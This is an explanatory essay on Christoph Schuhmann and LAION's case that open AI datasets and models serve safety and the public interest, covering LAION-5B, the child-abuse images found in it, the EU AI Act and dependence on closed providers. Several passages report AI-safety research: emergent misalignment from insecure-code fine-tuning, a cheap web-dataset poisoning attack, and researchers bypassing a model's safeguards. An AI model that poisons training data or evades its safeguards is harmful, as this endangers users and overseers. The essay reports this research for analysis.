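# Christoph Schuhmann's argument that open AI serves safety and the public interest

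## Who is Christoph Schuhmann, and what does he argue?

Christoph Schuhmann is a German schoolteacher and a co-founder of LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, a non-profit association that publishes free AI datasets and models. He argues that AI models and the data behind them should be open to everyone. His argument mostly concerns foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt to many uses. A handful of companies build the most capable ones, and most of these companies sell access to their models without releasing them. Schuhmann holds that this arrangement is bad for safety and for the public. His critics answer that once anyone can download a powerful model, nobody can recall it, whatever people do with it.

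Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science, came to AI as an amateur. The Japan Times reported in April 2023 that the only sign of LAION at his house on the outskirts of Hamburg was its name in pencil on the mailbox. In *AI as a Superpower*, an interview with the developer platform devmio, Schuhmann (2023) said he had learned to work with volunteers years earlier, when he made a crowdfunded documentary about schools without grades or a curriculum and then taught people how to found such schools. LAION does not pay him. Its *Team* page lists him as organizational lead and Jenia Jitsev of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre as scientific lead.

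### How LAION built its datasets

In early 2021 the company OpenAI presented DALL-E, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Schuhmann was stunned and asked on Discord, a chat platform, what an open version would need. A programmer, Philip Wang, had already written open code for such a model, but it still needed data in the form of a huge set of pictures, each with a text describing it.

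In the interview on MLcon's site, Schuhmann described a method that starts with Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies the HTML code of a large part of the web every two to three months. A script extracts links to images from that code, together with their alt text, the short description that web authors attach to a picture. Much alt text has little to do with its picture, so the pairs are filtered using CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP turns the image and the text into separate lists of numbers, and pairs whose lists are not similar enough are dropped. Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, gives the similarity cut-off for LAION-5B, the larger of LAION's two main datasets, as 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the language of the caption, and considers that narrow margin the biggest influence on what the dataset contains. OpenAI has said little about the data it trained CLIP on,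 although CLIP was used to select the contents of this open dataset.

The remaining data is a table of links and captions. LAION does not store the pictures, so anyone who wants to train a model has to download them from the original websites. Schuhmann, who says he is not a lawyer, relies here on a European copyright exception that lets non-profit research bodies copy and analyse openly accessible material if they publish their results.

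For the first run, Schuhmann wrote some admittedly messy code in Google Colab, a service that provides computing power through the browser. A volunteer who turned out to be 15 wrote a server to distribute the work, and soon 50 Colab sessions were running at once. Within a few weeks they had 3 million pairs, and strangers began offering idle work computers or spare graphics cards. After three months the group had 413 million pairs, which it released as LAION-400M, a dataset over 30 times the size of Google's Conceptual 12M. LAION-5B followed with about five billion. *LAION Roars*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, puts the volunteers' costs at roughly $10,000.

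The data went through one more filter before it reached the image generator Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann trained a small model to estimate from CLIP's numbers how attractive a picture is on a scale of one to ten, ran it over 2.3 billion images and called the result LAION-Aesthetics. In 2022 he sent it to Robin Rombach, then a student in Heidelberg, whose team trained the generator's first prototype on it. The start-up Stability AI later took over the model and named it Stable Diffusion. Large companies also used the free data. The slides in LAION's *Democratizing AI through community organizing* list Google's Imagen and the video generator Make-A-Video as projects that used LAION-400M.

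### Who paid

Schuhmann describes the association itself as little more than a bank account. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave most of the money. Stability AI gave some money and a great deal of computing power. Approved LAION members could use any idle GPUs (the processors used to train AI models) in its cluster, which had 4,000 GPUs and later 5,600.

LAION gained access to public supercomputers through researchers. Jitsev's group used JUWELS, a machine at Jülich that Helmholtz (2023), the German research association, described as the country's most powerful for deep learning. With Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, LAION obtained 6 million GPU hours on the American supercomputer Summit. Falling Walls (2023), a science foundation that honoured LAION that year, also names a third machine, Frontier.

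Some critics of AI art have called LAION a satellite of Stability AI. Schuhmann denies it, pointing out that Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, began helping when LAION-5B was already just under 70 percent done, by Schuhmann's own figures, and attached no conditions. That supports his account of where the dataset came from, though the two organisations did grow close afterwards. Schuhmann and Rombach came together because Mostaque wanted to support Rombach, and LAION trained one of its largest CLIP models on Stability's machines.

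### What LAION means by "open"

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access to the model only as a service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, even if the developer doesn't publish the data or training code. An open dataset is training data, or an index of links to it such as LAION-5B, that anyone can download and inspect.

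LAION asks for more than the release of a model's weights. Its *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, from April 2023, lists the data, the training code, the inference code (used to run the finished model) and the trained model itself as parts of an open-source release. This matters for the safety argument because an outsider with only the weights can run a model, probe it and train it further, but cannot look up what it learned from or repeat the training to check a claim about it.

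The dispute over what counts as open has continued. The Open Source Initiative (2025), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, urged the European Commission to clarify that AI systems with restrictive licences do not count as open source under the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. In its second letter of 2023, LAION proposed that companies publish their foundation models but keep the rights to the specialised versions they build from them.

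### The superpowers analogy

Schuhmann made his case to devmio by replacing "AI" with "superpowers" in the claim that AI should be open source so that the general public can have it. In his scenario, only OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, five other companies and perhaps the American and Chinese governments have superpowers and decide what to do with them. Someone might trust a government to want the best for its citizens, but Schuhmann doubts that the same trust extends to a company with products to sell.

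He then addresses the objection that some people would do terrible things with superpowers. A pessimist might think 10, 20 or 30 percent of people would, and conclude that the state must keep control. Schuhmann thinks malicious people are clearly a minority, and that if everybody has superpowers, the decent majority can use theirs to act against the destructive few. He says there would also be superpower art, music and computer games, and more productive companies. Which world a person prefers, he says, depends on their view of people.

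He grants that AI and superpowers are different, but he uses the comparison to explain his worry about dependence. If the whole world works with tools like ChatGPT and a few companies own them, those companies can refuse a task as unethical, suspend a user for an hour, or permanently ban someone whose request competes with a Microsoft product.

In the interview on MLcon's site, Schuhmann also makes an argument about timing that does not depend on the analogy. He assumes that "this technology is coming one way or another", and argues that open release gives university researchers an early start on studying it. If a few laboratories perfect image generation in private, sooner or later it will leak or someone will copy it, and society will meet it unprepared, with researchers who have never had a chance to look at the code.

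### Statements from 2023 to 2026

Schuhmann gave the devmio interview, published on 21 June 2023, before the petition that made his position widely known. On 29 March, in *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked governments for a publicly funded supercomputing centre, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory, to produce open-source models. They were partly responding to a recent proposal to slow AI research. They wrote that a slowdown would leave companies and states to continue in secret while public researchers lost the means to check them. The petition reserves the riskiest work for laboratories with security levels like those in biology, rather than asking for everything to be released immediately.

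Smith's *'Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI'* (2023) is a 26 April interview with Schuhmann for the news site Sifted. In it, he called legislation to slow AI a "lost battle" and used the image of a magic wand instead of superpowers. He also gave an interview that spring to The Inside View, a podcast about AI. On 28 April, LAION announced the first letter to the European Parliament in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023). The Guardian covered it on 4 May in *EU urged to protect grassroots AI research* (2023). LAION signed the letter as an organisation, and Schuhmann's name is not among the individual supporters.

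Schuhmann does appear among the supporters of the second letter, LAION's *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, alongside Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. LAION's claims had become stronger since April, when it wrote that open-source AI promotes safety through transparency. By September it was calling open models "inherently safer" than closed ones, with Linux as its example. LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), the announcement of 21 September, described open source as the gold standard for AI security.

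His longest later statement dates from just after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. On the podcast Altitude Accelerator's *The Rise and Fall… and RISE Of Sam Altman*, Schuhmann said that the news had stunned him at first, but that on reflection he expected OpenAI to carry on as before, with a few cosmetic changes. He argued that once OpenAI had agreed to share its research results with Microsoft, its staff could move there at any time, and the non-profit board no longer had any important say. He called the centralisation of power the big danger, and said he would prefer an assistant that runs on his own hardware, follows his own values, and tells him when he has spent too little time with his child.

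The texts from 2023 are still the fullest account of Schuhmann's reasoning. LAION's *Press* page lists later coverage, in English and German, of the group's releases and of a photographer's legal complaint, but no long interview with him after a Forbes piece on the same OpenAI crisis.

The releases continued in January 2025, when LAION brought out BUD-E, a learning assistant that Intel's *Introducing BUD-E 1.0* (2025) presents as open source and protective of privacy. The school version stores conversations only in the pupil's browser, and each school chooses which model answers. The model can be commercial, so BUD-E may well be open software running on a closed model. In June 2025 Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues published EmoNet, a set of open tools for reading emotions, in *Do They See What We See?* (2025). The tools work from faces and voices, according to Gülen's *EmoNet signals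 new wave of emotionally aware AI models* (2025). Five months earlier, in the BUD-E announcement, LAION had advised against using emotion recognition in the EU without careful review, because the AI Act treats it as high-risk.

In August 2026, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, including Schuhmann, released 1.3 billion links to online videos, described in *LAION Big Video Dataset* (2026). They had downloaded 80 million of the videos, or 10 million hours (13 million in the headline on LAION's *Blog*). Their stated reason is close to the petition's. They argue that large video datasets and the models trained on them are concentrating in a few mostly proprietary companies, and that independent researchers cannot check the results. LAION calls the dataset open, but its terms prohibit commercial use, a restriction that the standard definition of open-source software does not allow.

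### The three claims

Schuhmann's case rests on three claims, and the one about safety is the most detailed. He says that outsiders can find and fix the dangers of AI only if they have access to the models and the data. In the petition, Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that access to training data lets researchers understand precisely what a model learns, which they cannot do through a company's interface. His favourite example is Have I Been Trained, a search tool that a group of artists built with LAION's own code so that people could find their pictures in LAION-5B and ask websites to take them down. He conceded at the time that the dataset held questionable images that the filters had missed, and LAION later had to remove links to child abuse images from it. Speaking to Altitude Accelerator, he asked whether one company's safety team is really better than all the safety experts in the scientific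 community.

On power, Schuhmann argues that closed laboratories make everyone else dependent on them. Schools, public agencies and whole countries come to rely on a few corporations that answer to no public body, and all the data flows to the same five or six providers. Open models, he argues, would let a small company or a town administration adapt a model to its needs while keeping control of the weights and data. He does not accuse the companies of malice, because he thinks they are doing what makes sense for them. He blames citizens who have not pushed their governments to offer an alternative.

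The claim about Europe is that it needs AI it can run and govern itself, which politicians call technological sovereignty. LAION makes this claim more strongly in its letters than Schuhmann does in his interviews. In April 2023 LAION warned that Europe might pass a point of no return and become a mere consumer of foreign technology. It offered open models as the way out, since Europeans can train, host and oversee them at home. But the petition also addressed the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and in November Schuhmann wanted public AI institutions in the US and India as well, and did not mind one in China. His own worry about Europe was narrower. He told devmio he feared that if the AI Act classed general-purpose models as high-risk, only big technology companies could afford to comply, and volunteer groups like LAION would have to stop.

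## Does openness help outsiders find and fix dangers?

In its April 2023 letter to the European Parliament, LAION said that releasing data, code and weights together lets researchers and authorities audit a model's performance, develop ways to interpret what happens inside it, identify risks and prepare countermeasures. The September letter added that other laboratories can check a developer's claims about an open model by repeating experiments on it.

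Researchers can do only part of this work through a paid interface. They can send a closed model thousands of questions and record the answers, which may be enough to show that it gives dangerous advice. But the answers don't show what inside the model produced them, and the company can replace the model halfway through a study. With the weights, researchers can watch and alter the model's internal activity. Tracing a behaviour to its source also requires the training data. The developers of the open-weight models Llama, Mistral and Gemma do not disclose theirs, as LAION (2024) complained.

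### What researchers have done with open models

Researchers discovered a failure called emergent misalignment without having the model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train its closed model GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure computer code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time.

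They could not use that service to see what had changed inside GPT-4o. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reproduced the effect in open-weight models, the smallest of which had only half a billion weights. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the same group compared a model's internal activity during misaligned and normal answers, and extracted the difference as a single pattern. Removing this pattern from other versions of the model, trained on different harmful data, largely stopped the misaligned answers. OpenAI's own researchers reported a comparable pattern inside GPT-4o that same month, but outsiders could repeat only the work on the open models.

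Open data lets researchers trace a model's behaviour to its training data. For *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and colleagues tested 14 CLIP-type models, some trained on LAION-400M and others on the two billion English-language pairs in LAION-5B. They had the models choose among labels for portraits. Among the larger models, training on the bigger dataset raised the probability of labelling a Black man a criminal by 65 percent, and a Latino man by 69 percent. Among the smaller models, it lowered these probabilities by 20 and 47 percent respectively. The team could compare models of the same design that differed in their training data, which is very hard when a company discloses neither.

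### The comparison with Linux

LAION claimed in April that openness promotes safety. This could be true even if open models did more harm than closed ones overall, because the claim is only that transparency helps. The September claim that open models are "inherently safer" is about their overall effect, and "inherently" implies that it holds whatever people do with the models. LAION briefly argued for it on the grounds that a larger community can detect and fix more vulnerabilities, as the security of the Linux operating system shows.

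When someone finds a flaw in Linux, they can usually point to the faulty lines of code. A maintainer rewrites them, and people who run Linux install the update because the flaw endangers their own machines. Many machines go without updates for years, but their owners would generally benefit from the fix.

To fix a flaw that a model learned in training, the developer has to retrain the model or correct it with further training, then test whether the flaw is gone or only harder to trigger. There is no faulty line of code to correct, and the flaw may be spread across many weights. Users may also not want the fix. When someone uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a classmate, the classmate is harmed, and the person running the generator has an incentive to keep the old version.

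Linux is a better analogy for datasets, because a dataset like LAION-5B is a list from which its maintainers can delete bad entries. LAION-5B should therefore be a favourable test of the September claim.

### How outsiders found the illegal images

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that LAION-5B contained links to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies the misuse of technology. The work began in September 2023 with a tip from another researcher, who according to Fortune (2023) had noticed suspicious keywords in the image captions. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that this researcher had been unable to get anyone to act.

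The law does not allow researchers to search for such images, so Thiel needed a method that didn't involve opening any. LAION had published a classifier's score for how likely each of its pictures was to be pornographic. Thiel's team submitted links with high scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. They sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view the material and could remove errors.

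The team then searched LAION-5B for pictures with CLIP numbers similar to those of the confirmed images. This gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to run through PhotoDNA. For images that might not be in any database yet, they used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent the most likely cases to the Canadian centre. They also compared exact fingerprints in the dataset's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such images. The Stanford Internet Observatory said in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that its researchers viewed no abuse images and reported their matches to both centres.

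Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations had validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30 percent of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so developers who had downloaded the pictures earlier had probably trained on more. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true figure could be two to five times as high.

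This is strong evidence for the mechanism LAION describes. The team worked from the links, scores and fingerprints LAION had published, and Thiel told Hendrix the analysis was possible only because LAION had been open about the training material. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. Stanford scanned only LAION's data, so its result doesn't show that closed datasets are cleaner.

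The study also shows how hard it is to trace a model's behaviour to particular training data. Thiel had the index, and anyone could download the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which its developers had trained on part of the dataset. Even so, Thiel could not establish how much the abuse images contributed to the model's ability to produce new ones. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, and Thiel concluded only that the abuse images probably had some influence beyond that. The petition's claim that training data shows researchers precisely what a model learns was too strong.

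### Two years of warnings

Outsiders had been raising concerns about LAION's data since October 2021, when Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe reported in *Multimodal datasets* that LAION-400M contained pornography, images of rape and racist slurs. LAION then built LAION-5B, which was more than ten times the size. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane and colleagues compared captions from LAION-400M with captions from the English part of LAION-5B and found that hateful content was nearly 12 percent more common in the larger set. They also found that filtering based only on images misses harmful text.

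These audits did not focus on child abuse images, but 404 Media found public chats from as early as 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that the data contained such images. Before release, LAION filtered for them with a classifier and a list of keywords. It chose to leave in other explicit and racist material so that safety researchers could study it. Thiel thought some of the keywords made little sense. "Underaged", for instance, is a legal concept that a model would probably not have learned to recognise in a picture. Thiel said LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the data if it had consulted a child-protection organisation.

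Outsiders looked for dangers and published what they found, but their warnings did not lead to an adequate repair for two years. LAION treated finding and fixing as one process in its September 2023 letter, but a fix also needs someone with the time, expertise and right partners, and a volunteer group may be short of all three.

### Taking the dataset down and cleaning it

LAION (2023) announced on 19 December that it was temporarily withdrawing its datasets. It later complained that it had heard about the study from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because people who find security flaws in software such as Linux normally tell the maintainers first, so that they can fix the flaws before attackers learn of them.

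LAION could not safely clean the list by removing only the illegal links. Anyone with the old version could have compared it with the new one, and the difference would have been a directory of child abuse images. Thiel at first hoped simply to trim the links, but came to think that the dataset needed a much more drastic revision.

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had obtained more than 16 million hashes (short codes computed from a file or a web address) of known abuse material from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and more hashes from Thiel. LAION compared these with the hashes it already had for the pictures in LAION-5B and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any. Thiel's list accounted for 1,714 of the matches and the British charity's for 18. LAION then removed about 65 million other entries that had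 a very high pornography score and suspicious words in the caption. This hides the illegal links among millions of other removed links, and it may also catch abuse images that nobody has catalogued. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries.

LAION had those hashes of its own pictures because of another outside study. Carlini and colleagues, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), showed that an attacker could buy expired web domains listed in a published index and put new pictures at the old addresses. They calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M. The attack works because the list is public. LAION responded by computing a hash for each picture, so users can check that they have downloaded the original. Outsiders found a weakness and LAION supplied a fix, much as one would expect from the Linux analogy.

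LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands of illegal links, but it is an upper bound only for material that the child-protection organisations already knew about. Exact hashes also miss pictures that have been resized or recompressed, as Thiel had pointed out. The matching could therefore have missed an unknown number of images, although the broader cut will have removed some of them.

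The repair did not reach the copies already in use. LAION could only urge people who held the old dataset to delete or clean it. Thiel thought most of the harm came from the models rather than the dataset, and estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The report recommended withdrawing those that had no added safety measures. The start-up Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself off Hugging Face only around the time Re-LAION-5B came out, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). A company that hosts its own model can block requests and check outputs after the fact, which Thiel told Hendrix is easier than patching a model it has released.

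LAION concluded from the affair that open datasets are the safest kind, because anyone can inspect and improve them. Thiel thought that a scrape of the entire internet, if anyone made one at all, should have stayed within a research operation and received far more scrutiny before release. Thiel is more convincing about timing, since a few vetted teams with the same index could have run all these checks before anyone trained a model on it. But nobody had commissioned such a check. It happened because a researcher with no special access read some captions and became worried. LAION has since moved towards Thiel's position by requiring people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

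### People who never agreed to be in it

The illegal images are an extreme case of a wider objection, that the artists whose work LAION-5B links to and the people in its photographs never agreed to be included. In the interview on MLcon's site, Schuhmann replied that the index helps these people because they can search it with Have I Been Trained and have their pictures taken down.

People cannot do even this with a closed dataset. But the reply leaves the work to the people affected, who first have to know that the dataset exists. Taking a picture off a website also doesn't delete the copies that developers have already downloaded or change the models trained on them. Children are unlikely to search for their own pictures. In 2024 Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch searched for some of them and sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private details about children. LAION could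 confirm this for only some of the links but removed all that matched entries in its dataset. The public index made that possible, though only for the children whose pictures Han happened to find.

A photographer sued LAION in Germany for downloading one of his pictures while it built its dataset. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reports that the Hamburg appeal court ruled against him in December 2025 because it held that the copyright exceptions for text and data mining covered the download, even though commercial companies can use the dataset. The Federal Court of Justice heard his further appeal on 3 September 2026 and may have to put questions to the European Court of Justice before ruling, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. It had not ruled by early December, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026)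 gives 17 December as the date of its decision.

### Outside evaluators in closed laboratories

When Schuhmann compared a company's own safety team with the scientific community in 2023, those seemed to be the only two choices. Since then, closed laboratories have begun to give selected outsiders access.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact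 confidential information and ask for delays.

METR published its first results from this route in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders could not have worked this out from downloaded weights, because the question was about what was happening inside the company. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the arrangement did not stop METR from publicly contradicting Anthropic.

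But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That may well be a sound reason, but readers still cannot check the estimate. With LAION-5B, readers could check the public index, and LAION could compare Thiel's findings with its own records and dispute their scope.

Embedded evaluators can report a danger before a release, when the company can still fix or hold back the model. Thiel's study came after thousands of people had built on Stable Diffusion. But the person whose tip began that study would probably not have been on any company's list of approved evaluators. Thiel proposed making the training data of closed models publicly auditable, which would let outsiders search the data without giving them the weights. Neither announcement offers this. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it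 gives METR, and more limited rights to publish.

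## Would open AI spread power and make Europe independent?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which outsiders could work inside their laboratories, and on what terms. Schuhmann's second claim is about the similar control that owners of closed models have over ordinary users. A school that uses a closed model has only a contract with the owner, who can raise the price, change what the model will answer, replace it with another model or close the account. If the school downloads an open-weight model instead, it keeps its copy whatever the developer does later.

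In the petition, Schuhmann and colleagues objected to relying on the benevolence of companies that chase short-term profit. Schuhmann told Smith that big technology companies should still be able to do business, but that smaller ones should benefit from AI "without becoming completely dependent".

In its April 2023 letter, LAION applied this argument to Europe. It feared that Europe would only consume AI and have no say in how the technology developed, and it saw open models as a way to avoid this. A hospital, for example, could adapt an open model to its records without sending them to the company that made the model.

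The letter combines two kinds of independence. The hospital only needs to run a model somebody else has built, and any good open-weight model would do. To influence how the technology develops, Europe would probably have to build models itself, which is much more expensive.

### The public supercomputer

In their petition, Schuhmann and colleagues mainly called for building a public computing centre with at least 100,000 accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) to work on models of the scale of GPT-4. Experts from the research community would run it, and elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee it.

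Schuhmann told Smith that governments would need to invest $1 billion to $5 billion. If that was meant to cover the petition's 100,000 accelerators, it allows $10,000 to $50,000 for each, including the building to house them. *CERN for AI*, a later plan by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposed spending 30 to 35 billion euros over three years to give Europe competitive computing power. Schuhmann's target was ambitious for a public laboratory in 2023, but within two years, and before *CERN for AI* was written, Elon Musk's company xAI had started using a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Europe's eight public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, and Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

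Schuhmann wanted a board of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from medium-sized businesses to run the facility. Politicians and scientists would elect the board "without years of bureaucracy", and it would quickly decide which applicants could use the machine, provided they passed "basic security checks". The board would have some of the power he objects to in companies, because it could decide who gets to train a large model. Voters could at least replace the politicians who helped choose it. But Schuhmann and his co-authors did not explain how the participating governments would share control.

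In *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), the think tank Open Future welcomed the idea because it gave governments something to do besides regulate companies. Open Future said the petition would democratise AI in two ways, through public oversight of its development and open release of the results. A company that publishes its weights offers open release without public oversight.

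The petition collected 3,627 signatures. *Securing Our Digital Future* (openPetition, 2023) states that the petitioner never submitted it, but also lists a submission on 1 June 2023, four weeks before the collection was due to end. The page marks the last step as failed.

### What the AI Act gives open models

LAION asked the European Parliament to exempt open-source models, where appropriate, from AI Act rules meant for closed services. It also asked for rules in proportion to risk, so that the Act would not treat every foundation model as high-risk. Finally, it wanted the EU to build large public computing facilities for AI research.

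The first request succeeded in part. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of that part of the Act, contains an exception for developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that these developers do not have to draw up technical documentation or supply information to companies that build the model into their own products. They still have to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, meaning the products people build on models, unless they fall under the Act's rules for high-risk, prohibited or certain other uses.

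Article 53's exemption for open models does not cover those with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, openness alone is not enough to excuse such a model from the rules. A volunteer group with a modest model therefore has less paperwork, but a public facility that released an open rival to the best closed models would probably have to meet all the duties.

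The exception also requires less openness than LAION asks for, because a developer who publishes the summary can keep the data and the training code private and still qualify. Most developers keep the data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

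The Act largely meets LAION's second request. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models instead of classing them all as high-risk, but it keeps the term "general-purpose AI", which LAION had called vague.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment postpones many duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, adds new prohibitions and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Your AI Reference, an anonymous website, says that the political agreement behind the amendment left the core duties for general-purpose models unchanged. The exception for open models therefore probably still stands, though the website is weak evidence.

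Schuhmann had feared that volunteer groups like LAION would have to stop. LAION was still releasing large collections in August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models took effect. But those duties apply to models, and LAION's collection of video links is a dataset, so its release is little evidence of whether volunteers have the resources to comply.

### The suspension of June 2026

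Three years after Schuhmann warned about dependence, Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models in one evening. On 9 June 2026, the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said it had 90 minutes to comply.

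The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

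The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, customers lost access to Fable 5 over something they could still do with other models.

This is close to what Schuhmann had warned about, except that a government made the decision. In his superpowers scenario, he had worried more about companies than governments. A European customer of an American company has to trust both the company and the US government, without being a US citizen.

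The practical damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, and the order did not affect Anthropic's older models. The precedent is more worrying. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, and that OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch".

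No foreign government can switch off a model that a European company has downloaded and runs on its own machines, so the sovereignty claim is right on this point. Washington might still stop an American developer from publishing its next model. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Even a ban would have left existing copies running.

### How far behind are the open models?

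Independence is worth less if the independent model is much worse. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open-weight model and the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

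The gap has not narrowed steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from some time after DeepSeek-R1, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally. Raschka points out that these comparisons also leave out models that closed laboratories have not released.

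Open models' lag of three or even ten months behind closed ones hardly matters to a town administration that wants to sort letters or summarise minutes. Mozilla calculated in September 2026 that, because of the lag, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. Either kind would be good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

The delay matters more for the claim about power. The best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in what the newsletter Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up". A company that is first with a new ability can charge for it until an open model matches it. Open models shorten that period and push down the price afterwards, which limits the company's power but doesn't remove its head start with each new ability.

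### What a download leaves out

*Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, questions whether most of the power lies in a model's weights. It argues that the leading companies' advantage increasingly comes from the servers, safety tools, legal compliance support and continual engineering around the model. An organisation that downloads a model has to build or buy these. The EU has about 5 to 6 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75 percent in the United States, and fewer than two qualified candidates for every three vacancies for advanced AI engineers.

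Mozilla, which favours open AI, found much the same problem in a survey of developers. Of those surveyed, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, but their open projects were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. The cost of computing was the most common complaint. Western Europe was one of only two regions where closed models were more widely used.

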